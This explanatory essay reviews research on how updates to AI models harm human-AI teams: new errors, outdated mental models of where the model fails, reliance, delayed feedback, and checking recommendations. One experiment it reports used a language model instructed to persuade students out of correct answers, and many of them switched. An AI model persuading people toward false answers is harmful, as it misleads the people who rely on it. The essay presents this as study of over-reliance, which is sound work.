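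A developer might try to shorten the delay by telling users what has changed. Bansal sees this as a useful addition to compatible updates, but notes that updates may come too often for experts to reasonably retrain for each one, and that a single update can alter the model's mistakes in many places at once. The changes may also be impossible to describe in terms that people understand, as with a self-driving car that processes data from many sensors.

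Frequent updates also leave less time for each one's benefits to outweigh its harm. If every update makes new errors in cases that users have learned to leave to the model, and the next version arrives before the last one's benefits have made up for those errors, the harm to the team's decisions can accumulate even as the model keeps improving.

### How strong the evidence is

The CAJA experiment supports the claim that a more accurate model can lower a team's results, but neither the workshop paper nor Bansal's thesis reports how many workers were in each update group, how large the differences were, or whether they were statistically significant. The main evidence is a graph of scores over the 150 rounds. In the related experiments on learning Marvin's mistakes, each condition had 25 workers, of whom about 19 remained after the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter.

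The comparison with no update has another weakness, because no group of workers played 150 rounds with the original Marvin for this purpose. Bansal explains that the researchers took scores from their earlier experiments, which had no update, and extended them by assuming that workers had nothing more to learn after round 75. If workers would have kept improving, this estimate is too low and the graph understates the harm done by the incompatible update. If they would have become tired or careless, the graph overstates the harm.

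The estimate also excludes the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. The description of the update experiment doesn't mention a similar exclusion. If the update groups included their lowest scorers, the comparison makes all three updates look worse than they were.

The comparison between compatible and incompatible updates avoids these problems, since both groups played the later rounds. Both also switched from a two-feature rule to a three-feature one and received equally accurate versions of Marvin. A difference between their scores is therefore good evidence that the harm came from the new errors rather than from the change itself or the more complicated rule. But without group sizes or a significance test, it is hard to judge how much of the difference could be due to chance.

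Another experiment supports the idea that mental models matter. The researchers asked workers to describe when they thought Marvin was wrong, then classified the descriptions as correct, partly correct, unsure or wrong without looking at the workers' scores. Workers with correct descriptions earned the most, followed by those with partly correct ones. The researchers did not control who learned when Marvin was wrong, so some of this difference may reflect how carefully people played.

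The game probably exaggerates the harm an update would do in tasks where people have expertise or can check the model's answer. Workers could not draw on expertise in the game. This isolates the effect of knowing when Marvin fails, but an experienced doctor can sometimes see that a prediction makes no sense, which might protect them from the model's errors. Workers also could not check Marvin's answer before accepting it, and Bansal acknowledges that mental models may be unnecessary when a person can quickly verify a recommendation.

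In other respects the experiment probably understates the harm. Workers found out immediately whether an answer was right, Marvin's mistakes followed a rule they could see, and the button gave them a perfect alternative whenever they were in doubt. Few real jobs offer all of that, so people at work may take much longer to recover from an incompatible update.

### A later experiment with a real update

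The most similar later experiment used two versions of a commercial model but did not repeat the CAJA test. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for portraits from the time of the American Civil War. Participants looked through lists of similar faces produced by one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. On the photographs used in the study, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and returned about 20 faces per search, while the older one found 54% and returned 378.

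Each participant did eight searches. The researchers chose the model at random for each search and didn't say which one it was. From the second search on, participants had to judge whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

In a study by Mohanty and colleagues, participants reported a change in 57% of comparisons where the model had changed and in 62% where it had not. The paper concludes that participants were better at noticing a change than at noticing that the model had stayed the same, but these figures suggest that people tended to say the model had changed whether or not it had.

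The experiment can't confirm or refute the CAJA result. Because the model might change at every search, participants had little opportunity to learn where either version failed, so they had no settled mental model for an update to disrupt. Their performance with each version also depended on both how good its list of faces was and how well they used it.

It does suggest one reason why relearning may start late. Participants judged whether the model had changed mainly by how accurate its results seemed. Neither the large difference in the number of faces nor the time a search took detectably affected their judgement. People who judge an update this way have to see its mistakes before they suspect a change, and by then they may have acted on several.

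### Training a model for the team outcome

The penalty for new errors described earlier makes an updated model behave more like the old one. Developers could also train a model directly for the results it produces together with a person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this with simulated users, who either accept the model's answer or solve the case alone at some cost in time and effort. The value of each outcome depends on β, the penalty for a wrong decision, and on the cost of that effort, written here as e:

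| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case alone | 1 − e | −β − e |

The model reports how confident it is in each answer, and the simulated user takes this figure as the true probability that the answer is right. If the user alone is right with probability a, accepting is the better choice when:

model's confidence ≥ a − e ÷ (1 + β)

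In the main experiments, the user never makes a mistake when working alone, effort counts as a loss of 0.5, and the penalty is 1. The user therefore accepts any answer with a model confidence of at least 75%. If the penalty rises to 5, the threshold rises to about 92%.

The user ignores the model's answers below the threshold, so its accuracy there makes no difference to the team. In the condition for harm, reliance is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Ordinary training is meant to improve accuracy on both sides of the threshold. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff, which can mean accepting lower accuracy on uncertain cases to get more answers that are both right and confident.

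They measured the result as an expected payoff, which depends on how much confidence the model placed in the correct answer, and as an actual payoff, which depends only on whether each decision was right or wrong. The table gives the changes for simple linear models relative to ordinary training, averaged over 50 random divisions of the data. The last two datasets are artificial.

| Data | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in expected payoff | Change in actual payoff |
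|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Credit risk (German) | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Reoffending | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Deaths in hospital | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Two moons | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Scenario1 | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |

On Scenario1, which the researchers designed to illustrate their argument, the less accurate model was the better teammate by both measures. On all four real datasets, the actual payoff fell, both in the original experiment and when the researchers repeated it with small neural networks.

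In the FICO result, whether training for the team outcome helped depends on the measure used. The training made the model uncertain about every case, so the simulated user solved them all alone, for a payoff of 0.5. Bansal and colleagues consider this reasonable because the ordinary model's expected payoff was only 0.487. But its actual payoff was 0.575, so by that measure the ordinary model had been helping and the training removed that benefit.

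To find out whether the training method was the problem, the researchers reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. Maximising the expected payoff still lowered the actual payoff on five of the six datasets. Searching directly for the highest actual payoff improved it on four, but the gains on real data were tiny, at 0.005 on the dataset of hospital deaths and 0.007 on the dataset of reoffending. A less accurate model can be more useful to a team, but these experiments give little reason to expect large benefits in practice.

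The possible benefit also depends on the user and the penalty for a mistake. For predicting deaths in hospital, the improvement in expected payoff was 0.127 when the user was right 80% of the time without the model, and 0.066 when the user was always right. It shrank to 0.008 when the penalty was 3 and disappeared at 5, because the user then accepted fewer of the model's answers. On the German credit data, however, the improvement grew as the penalty rose.

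All of these users were simulated. They believed the model's stated confidence and acted on it perfectly, so they could never have an outdated mental model. The experiments therefore don't cover the doctor who keeps following predictions for elderly patients because an earlier version got them right.

Bansal and colleagues outline an extension that would come closer. When users decide whether to rely on the model based on features of the case rather than the model's confidence, as a driver might learn to take over from an autopilot in bright sun, training could count the model's answers only where users are likely to accept them. A developer preparing an update could then put the most weight on cases that users have learned to leave to the old model. The developer would need data on which cases those are, and the researchers expect the training to be harder than in the simple version, where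 they already had trouble raising the actual payoff.

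## Reliance where the new errors fall

A hospital can record how often its doctors follow a model's recommendations, but that average poorly predicts how an update will affect their decisions, because two doctors may follow the model equally often and still rely on it for different patients.

### Two doctors with the same average

Suppose half of every 1,000 patients in the readmission example are elderly. The update corrects 50 errors, all among younger patients, and makes 20 new ones, all among elderly patients. One doctor follows 90% of the predictions for elderly patients and 30% of those for younger ones. Another specialises in elderly patients and prefers to judge them herself, so she follows 30% of the predictions for them and 90% of those for younger ones. Both doctors follow 60% of the predictions overall.

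| | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net change per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the model mostly for elderly patients | 50 × 0.30 = 15 | 20 × 0.90 = 18 | −3 |
| Relies on the model mostly for younger patients | 50 × 0.90 = 45 | 20 × 0.30 = 6 | +39 |

Someone who knew only the average would expect each doctor to gain 18 correct decisions, which is 60% of the net 30 corrections.

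A developer can avoid this mistake by recording reliance separately for each kind of case before the update, then comparing it with where the new errors fall on a test set. Bansal and colleagues go further in their definition of a locally compatible update, which specifies whether the user trusts the model on each possible input. Nobody could collect that much information about a real user, but reliance rates for a few broad groups, such as age bands or diagnoses, would be enough to tell these two doctors apart.

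### Following right advice and following wrong advice

Both doctors follow right and wrong predictions equally often within an age group, but real users may not. Following a right answer helps only if the person would have been wrong alone, and following a wrong answer does harm only if the person would have been right alone. If the person's accuracy alone is a, and they follow the model equally often whether or not their own answer is right, one new error reduces the expected number of correct decisions by:

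share of right answers followed × (1 − a) + share of wrong answers followed × a

Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time alone. If she follows 95% of a model's right predictions and 30% of its wrong ones, each new model error reduces her correct decisions by about 0.37 on average. If she follows 95% of both, the reduction is 0.95. The share of wrong predictions she follows affects this loss nine times as much as the share of right ones. Her overall reliance differs little between the two cases, because with a model that is correct for 95% of patients, she follows about 92% of its predictions in the first case and 95% in the second.

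Srinivasan and Thomason measured both rates in *Adjust for Trust*. Doctors diagnosed 30 patients from descriptions of their symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. The results cover cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

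If an update makes a doctor trust the model less, she will probably accept fewer of its new errors but also reject more of its right advice, including advice the update corrected. The study can't show how large this effect would be. The AI did not change during the study, and the researchers recorded doctors' trust without controlling it, so some of the difference between more and less trusting doctors may come from other differences between them.

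### Why reliance persists

A new error usually follows a run of right answers. One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) created a similar situation without updating a model. In it, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. An AI assistant then advised them on five of the questions. It was right on the first four for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer the student had got right. Students' confidence in those answers averaged 95%.

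Some students discussed each question with GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had instructed to be as persuasive as possible. Others saw only a message stating which answer was correct. The researchers also varied whether students learned the true answer after each question. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | First four answers right | First four answers wrong |
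|---|---|---|
| Conversation, true answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, true answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Short message, true answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Short message, true answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

When students could see that the assistant had been right four times, two-thirds of those who talked to it gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Among those who never learned the true answers, 38% gave theirs up. Feedback normally protects people against bad advice, but before an update it also builds the reliance that makes them follow the first new errors. Each group had only 39 to 61 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

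The assistant's arguments also made a large difference. A readmission score on a screen is more like the short message, which misled a quarter of students after four right answers. A chatbot that explains its recommendations is more like the conversation, although few chatbots are told to argue for false answers.

In an earlier experiment with 123 students, Jones and colleagues tracked how people responded as they saw an assistant make mistakes. Students learned the true answer after each question. When an assistant that was always wrong disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. On the fifth, chosen because students were unsure about it, 61% still accepted the assistant's answer. People may therefore keep following a model after several mistakes if they have little confidence in their own judgement.

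People's stated expectations can be equally slow to change. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who received AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change. Participants who never changed their rating stayed about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. The others reduced the gap from about 31 points to 21.

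Given equally surprising feedback, participants were also less likely to change a high rating than a low one. This suggests that users may be slow to revise their trust where they expect the model to be right, which is where new errors do the most harm. But some participants may have changed their minds slightly without changing their ratings, because they rounded their answers or didn't bother to move the slider.

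Some persistence is also reasonable. Biswas and colleagues compare their participants with a standard rule for revising an estimate in the light of new results:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + right answers seen) ÷ (S + all answers seen)

Here S is the weight given to the old estimate, measured in past cases. Suppose a doctor has seen 200 predictions for a certain group of patients, 95% of them right, and an update lowers the model's accuracy for that group to 60%. If she doesn't know about the update, she has good reason to set S at 200. It would then typically take about 267 more patients for her estimate of the model's accuracy to fall below 75%. If she knew about the update and set S at 10, it would take about 14. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone can revise her expectations exactly as the rule requires and still follow the updated model for far too long, because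 she is combining evidence about two different models.

### Late and missing outcomes

A person has to learn that a recommendation was wrong to notice a new error. They need to see several such errors, and what the cases have in common, to work out where the model now fails. It is harder to discover that the update fixed an old error, because the person has to see both the model's answer and the true outcome in a case where they have learned not to follow the model.

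Someone who no longer reads the predictions for younger patients gets no evidence that they have improved. Even a doctor who reads them may learn little, because the support programme can make it unclear whether a prediction was right. Users are therefore likely to notice an update's new errors before they notice the ones it fixed, and may judge the update more harshly than it deserves.

Delay adds to the number of new errors that people follow before they react:

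new errors followed = reliance × (errors needed to notice + new errors per day × delay in days)

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients a year and the updated model makes a new error on 20 of them. She follows the model for 95% of such patients until she has learned of three errors, then changes her behaviour. If she learns outcomes immediately, she follows about 2.9 new errors before she changes. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, she follows about 4.4 and changes only after 85 days. A developer who updates the model every three months would replace it just as she had begun to adapt.

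If people never learn the outcomes, their reliance may not change at all. Jones and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 128 students who were never told the true answers. On the final question, the assistant persuaded 90% of those it had advised correctly four times and 89% of those it had misled four times. Jones and colleagues point out that in ordinary life outcomes are often late or ambiguous, as with financial or career advice, and that many historical or personal questions never get a clear answer.

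Students without feedback had some sense that the bad assistant made more mistakes. When asked to rate how often each assistant said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the bad one 4.0 on average and the good one 3.0, but they followed both equally on the final question. A developer who surveyed users after an update could conclude from such ratings that users had noticed the updated model's errors, even though they were still acting on them.

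Users' own knowledge can partly replace feedback. In both experiments, the first question was one that students had been very confident about. When the assistant disagreed with them on it, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Right answers had no such advantage on the final question, where students were unsure.

### When reliance falls too far

A user who notices new errors may stop following the model in cases where its advice is still worth having. If the person alone is right with probability a in some group of cases, and the model with probability m, then following it with probability r gives an accuracy of:

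a + r × (m − a)

Reducing reliance helps only where the model is less accurate than the person. In the example with 500 elderly patients, the updated model makes 20 errors, so it is still right 96% of the time. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time alone and used to follow 95% of the predictions for these patients. If she keeps following them at that rate, the new errors lead her to make 19 more wrong decisions than before the update. If she ignores the model for all elderly patients, she makes another 28 or 29 on top of those, because she also gives up many right predictions that would have improved on her own judgement.

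She would do much better if she could tell which elderly patients the model gets wrong. Suppose all 20 errors occur among 40 patients with kidney disease. She would recover about 15 correct decisions by deciding alone for those 40 and following the model as before for the rest.

Experiments suggest that people can limit their distrust to the type of input where a system is unreliable. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), when a system's stated confidence was misleading for one type of input, users' trust fell for that type. But as few as five answers with misleading confidence lowered trust over many later interactions, which made people and the system less effective together. Users may therefore go on rejecting right answers after a later update fixes the fault.

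The evidence for a general overreaction is weaker. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after AI advice that contradicted a view they held strongly and barely moved them, and so probably seemed obviously wrong to them. On the next task, they revised their view in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. After adjustment for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the drop was only 0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant. Most of the original difference may be because some people rarely change their minds.

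Developers who want to win back users after a bad update may have to show them that the model has improved. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures. When people saw that the system had improved, they trusted it more than they had at the start. But if an update corrects errors in one group of cases and introduces them in another, showing users the corrections might also make them rely more on the model where the new errors are.

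Srinivasan and Thomason adjusted the advice to the user's current trust. Their assistant gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38%. However, users reported their trust after every decision, which would hardly be practical for hospital doctors, and the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.

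### Telling users about an update

A notice gives users a reason to put less weight on their experience with the old model. In the calculation above, this shortened a doctor's adjustment from about 267 patients to 14. But if she is told only that the model has changed, she has the same reason to doubt every prediction, including those in groups where nothing has changed.

General warnings seem to do little. Jones and colleagues told the students who talked to the assistant that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically about what it said. After seeing it give four right answers, two-thirds still accepted its wrong one.

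It is also uncertain whether people behave differently once they believe a model has changed. In the face-recognition experiment by Mohanty and colleagues, participants who thought the model had changed since their previous search scrolled through about two more results, but did not detectably search for longer or compare more faces. They said whether they thought the model had changed only after finishing the search, so they might have acted differently if the researchers had told them beforehand.

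The researchers conclude that participants gained little from the better model. They found 62.6% of the available matches with it and 56.1% with the older one. This comparison understates the benefit because it counts only matches that the model had included in its list, and the newer model included more. Combined with the models' own success rates, these figures suggest that participants found roughly 48% of all correct matches with the newer model and 30% with the older. People can evidently benefit from an update they don't know about, at least when they examine the model's results for themselves.

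Mohanty and colleagues also studied what users do when they are told that a model is new but not how it differs from the old one. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits, could switch between the two models for two weeks. Each investigated ten photographs and kept a diary.

The users formed contradictory theories about the models. One thought the new model focused on eyes and nose shape, and another thought it looked at hairstyle first. Someone guessed it read words written on the photographs. Two people thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. If such theories guide reliance, a notice that gives no details of the update could lead people to distrust the model in the wrong cases.

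The diaries give little evidence on whether people assume that an update is an improvement. Participants preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. But the new model was better, and participants in the online experiment had also rated it as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. Testing this assumption would require an update that made the model worse.

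### Showing users what changed

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat report an experiment that included harmful updates. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Participants watched a software agent move across a grid. The agent gained points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step.

In each of five rounds, participants corrected any of the agent's moves they disagreed with. The system then replaced the agent with the one that best matched their corrections, from a small set the researchers had trained in advance. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse, and divided them into four groups.

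| Group | Participants | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had changed |
| Same context | 62 | Both versions on the board where the participant had given corrections |
| Random context | 76 | Both versions on a randomly chosen board |
| Contrasting | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

Participants who saw a demonstration could accept or reject the update. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it favoured the version with the better average score over 18 boards. The contrasting group chose correctly most often. The difference was greatest for harmful updates, which this group judged correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-context group.

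People in the same-context group were better at judging whether an update had improved the agent on the board they had corrected. When it had, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the contrasting group. They were also more likely to say that the demonstration helped them see the effect of their corrections. A developer who chose between the two kinds of demonstration based on those answers would therefore have picked the one that was worse at revealing harmful updates.

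The percentages for harmful updates come from few judgements. They and the reported test statistic are consistent with 29 correct judgements out of 69 in the same-context group and 56 out of 77 in the contrasting group. The difference between the groups is large enough to take seriously, but 29 out of 69 is not clearly worse than a coin toss.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to an assumption that feedback always improves the agent. Another possible reason is that the system chose each update to match corrections on the board that the same-context group then saw, so some updates that were harmful overall probably looked better on that board. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on that board, but only 65% improved its average over all the boards. Participants who accepted a harmful update may have judged the demonstration correctly but had no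 way of knowing that it was unrepresentative.

In an experiment reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave feedback to a system trusted it less than people who did not. The researchers detected no significant effect on trust from a visible change in the system's accuracy.

In the notice-only group, the system adopted every update automatically, so its results cannot show whether a message helps people judge an update. The group's final agents scored 8.11 on average, compared with 9.77 in the contrasting group, but part of this gap must come from members being unable to refuse a harmful version.

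At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing another round themselves or letting their agent play. The contrasting group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. This is the study's best evidence about reliance, although it covers only a single decision, made after all five updates. More people let the agent play in the contrasting group than in the other groups, but the difference was statistically significant only against the random-context group.

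It is hard to predict how well the method would work for doctors or lenders, because the participants were not experts in any field and the task was a simple game with a known score for every board. To find similarly contrasting examples, a hospital would need past patients whose outcomes it knew. One striking example might also mislead its doctors. If it showed an error that the update had corrected among younger patients, they could reasonably prefer the updated model without knowing about its new errors among the elderly. They would need examples from both groups, because a doctor can follow the model for some patients but not others.

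## How far a recommendation can be checked

If people can quickly verify each recommendation, they may not need a mental model, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, and new errors should then do little harm. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. Before the decision, some check can show whether the recommendation is right.
2. The check takes much less effort than doing the task without the model.
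3. People carry it out even where the model has always been right.
4. The check does not miss the same errors that the model makes.

### What a new error costs someone who checks

Checking lets a person follow right recommendations more often than wrong ones. Let v be the share of right recommendations that the person follows, w the share of wrong ones, and h the person's accuracy alone (a in the earlier formulas). The earlier formula for the correct decisions lost to one new error then becomes:

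cost of a new error = v(1 − h) + wh

The gain from correcting an error has the same form, with the values of v, w and h for the corrected cases.

Someone who checks every recommendation perfectly has v = 1 and w = 0, so each new error reduces their expected number of correct decisions by 1 − h, because after rejecting a wrong answer they have to find the right one alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two imagined users, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both can tell perfectly when the model is right, yet with its help they reach only 82% and 55%. By the formula, each new error would reduce Avery's expected number of correct decisions by 0.2 and Blake's by 0.5.

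If the person never makes a mistake alone, perfect checking removes the harm completely. It also removes any gain in accuracy, because this person was already catching and repairing all of the old model's errors. The update can then only save time:

average time per case = time to check + share of wrong recommendations × time to do the task alone

Suppose a user spends 2 minutes checking each recommendation. If it is wrong, they do the task themselves, which takes another 10. The average time per task is 2.5 minutes with a model that is right 95% of the time and 2.2 minutes with one that is right 98% of the time. Every error adds the same 10 minutes, so any update that raises accuracy lowers the average, wherever its new errors fall.

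Few people check everything, however, and selective checking can bring the harm back. Suppose a programmer receives 1,000 suggestions from a coding model. The old version got 50 wrong, all among the 200 suggestions that involved dates, so the programmer learned to check only those and follow the rest. A check always shows whether a suggestion is right. When one is wrong, the programmer writes the code without the model and gets it right 90% of the time, which leaves about 5 errors. The update corrects all 50 of the old mistakes but makes 20 new ones in suggestions that don't involve dates. If the programmer still checks only the date suggestions, all 20 end up in the code.

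| What the programmer checks | Number of checks | Correct before update | Correct after update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 950 | 980 | +30 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 995 | 998 | +3 |
| 80% of suggestions about dates, 10% of the rest | 240 | 986 | 982 | −4 |

Selective checking was sensible with the old model, when 240 checks caught 40 of the 50 errors. After the update, the same number of checks caught only 2 of the 20 errors, because the programmer chose what to check using a mental model that the update had made wrong. People can therefore do without a mental model only if checking takes so little effort that they do it every time.

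### Tasks that are easy and hard to check

Fok and Weld compare checking a recommendation to checking the solution to a puzzle. Finding a way through a large maze can take a long time, but anyone can trace a path someone else has drawn. The table applies this comparison to other tasks.

| Task | Possible check | Effort compared with doing the task alone | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
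| Finding a route or solving an equation | Trace the route, or put the answer back into the equation | Usually much less | A shorter route |
| Writing program code | Run tests and read the code | Anything from much less to about the same | Faults that no test covers |
| Reading a medical image | Examine the image independently | About the same | Signs that the person can't see either |
| Forecasting an outcome | None before the outcome | Not applicable | Any wrong forecast |

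A small change in the question can make a check useless. A drawn path proves that a maze has a way out, but it doesn't prove that no other exit is closer. Fok and Weld expect that someone looking for the nearest of three exits would need to see the shortest path to each. Some checks may also be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the drawn path goes through a wall, the person knows that the path is wrong but not whether the maze has another way out.

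In some tasks, a thorough check takes so long that it cancels the benefit of using a model. Public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, may have to search video from a dozen cameras for a single case. They would have to watch hours of footage to be sure that an AI system had missed nothing, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) points out that this would defeat the purpose of using it.

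Doctors can partly check a diagnosis that a model makes from a medical image. If the model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, though a highlight inside the lung doesn't show that it is right. For some conditions, even a full investigation may not show whether the model was right. Hatherley notes that doctors have no universally accepted definition or test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

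The doctor in the readmission example can't check the prediction when she has to decide. She can confirm that the model received the right age and medical history, but nothing available to her that day shows whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Checking therefore offers no protection in the example that Bansal and colleagues used to explain the danger of updates.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

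Developers often make a model explain its recommendations in the hope that people will catch its errors. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves an individual decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear benefit of this kind from explanations. Fok and Weld made the classification themselves, after the results had appeared, so the pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks.

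Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which features had most influenced the model. Such explanations can look sensible even when the model's answer is wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model classifies a negative film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader would have to read all of it to find the mistake, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

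*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance. Online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, which crossed a wall when the answer was wrong.

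In the main experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no detectable difference in the 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help in the medium-sized ones too. Their explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of the alternatives, and the path saves little work in a small maze that is already easy to solve.

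Other versions of the experiment changed the effort needed to check the AI's answer or the reward for a correct one. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), participants accepted about as many wrong answers as they did without an explanation. They accepted fewer when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted no wrong answers, but only 15 people saw this version.

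None of these experiments included an update. They suggest that people would notice an obvious mistake whether or not the old version had made it too, which would protect them from new errors without any relearning. But the researchers made sure that the mistake was visible in every wrong path, and a real model can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Participants had also seen the AI fail during training, so they knew to expect mistakes. A user who has never seen the old version fail on a certain kind of case has less reason to look for mistakes there.

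### Rare errors and the choice of what to check

A check is worth making when:

chance of an error × loss avoided by catching it > cost of the check

If an uncaught error takes an hour to repair and a check takes 2 minutes, checking saves time when more than one recommendation in 30 is wrong. Suppose the old model was wrong in 1% of one group of cases and the updated model is wrong in 10%. A user who reasonably skipped the check before the update should now do it, but keeps skipping it until he or she notices the new errors. New errors can therefore do the most harm where the old model was reliable, because people tend to check those cases least.

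Attention may also weaken when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something, such as abnormal blood cells among normal ones, miss it more often when it is rare. Those findings concern people who label images, but checking a reliable model's output for occasional errors is a similar task.

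Conversations with chatbots contain too many claims for full checking to be practical. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking. It also cites evidence that people don't check results that confirm what they already believe. A user may therefore miss a new error that matches their expectations, even if a quick search would have exposed it.

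*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the consequences of a mistake. One, for example, would check a fact for a university essay. These answers are self-reported, and people may check less than they say. If the answers are roughly accurate, most users check selectively, like the programmer, or not at all.

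An update can also change how much checking a model needs without changing its accuracy much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that was reviewing 29.6% of the second system's work and switched to the first would fall short of 76% unless it reviewed more.

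### Reviewing code written with AI

When a programmer at a software company proposes a change, called a pull request, a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review process at a company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

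Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company turned to automated reviewers to make up the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers did at least as much work overall. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number with a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to criticise. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

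The volume of work probably explains this better than leniency towards AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for their size, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

The thinner review did not visibly reduce quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and that the company may have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-authored. Neither measure would include a new error that nobody has noticed.

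Developers of the underlying language models released three new versions during the study, but the company's records do not show which version each programmer used, so the study can't show whether any version brought new errors or whether reviewers caught them. It does show that a company can have a check that works for every recommendation and still apply it to a shrinking share of them as the number of recommendations grows.

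### Checks that miss the same errors

A check that catches only some errors leaves w above zero. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a test in which an AI system that looks for mistakes in scientific papers found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted, including 66.7% of those in formulas and 55.9% of those in ordinary text. If a person adopted every recommendation that such a checker passed, w would be 0.4. If h were 0.9 and the person also accepted every correct recommendation, each new error would reduce the number of correct decisions by an average of 0.46, compared with 0.1 under perfect checking.

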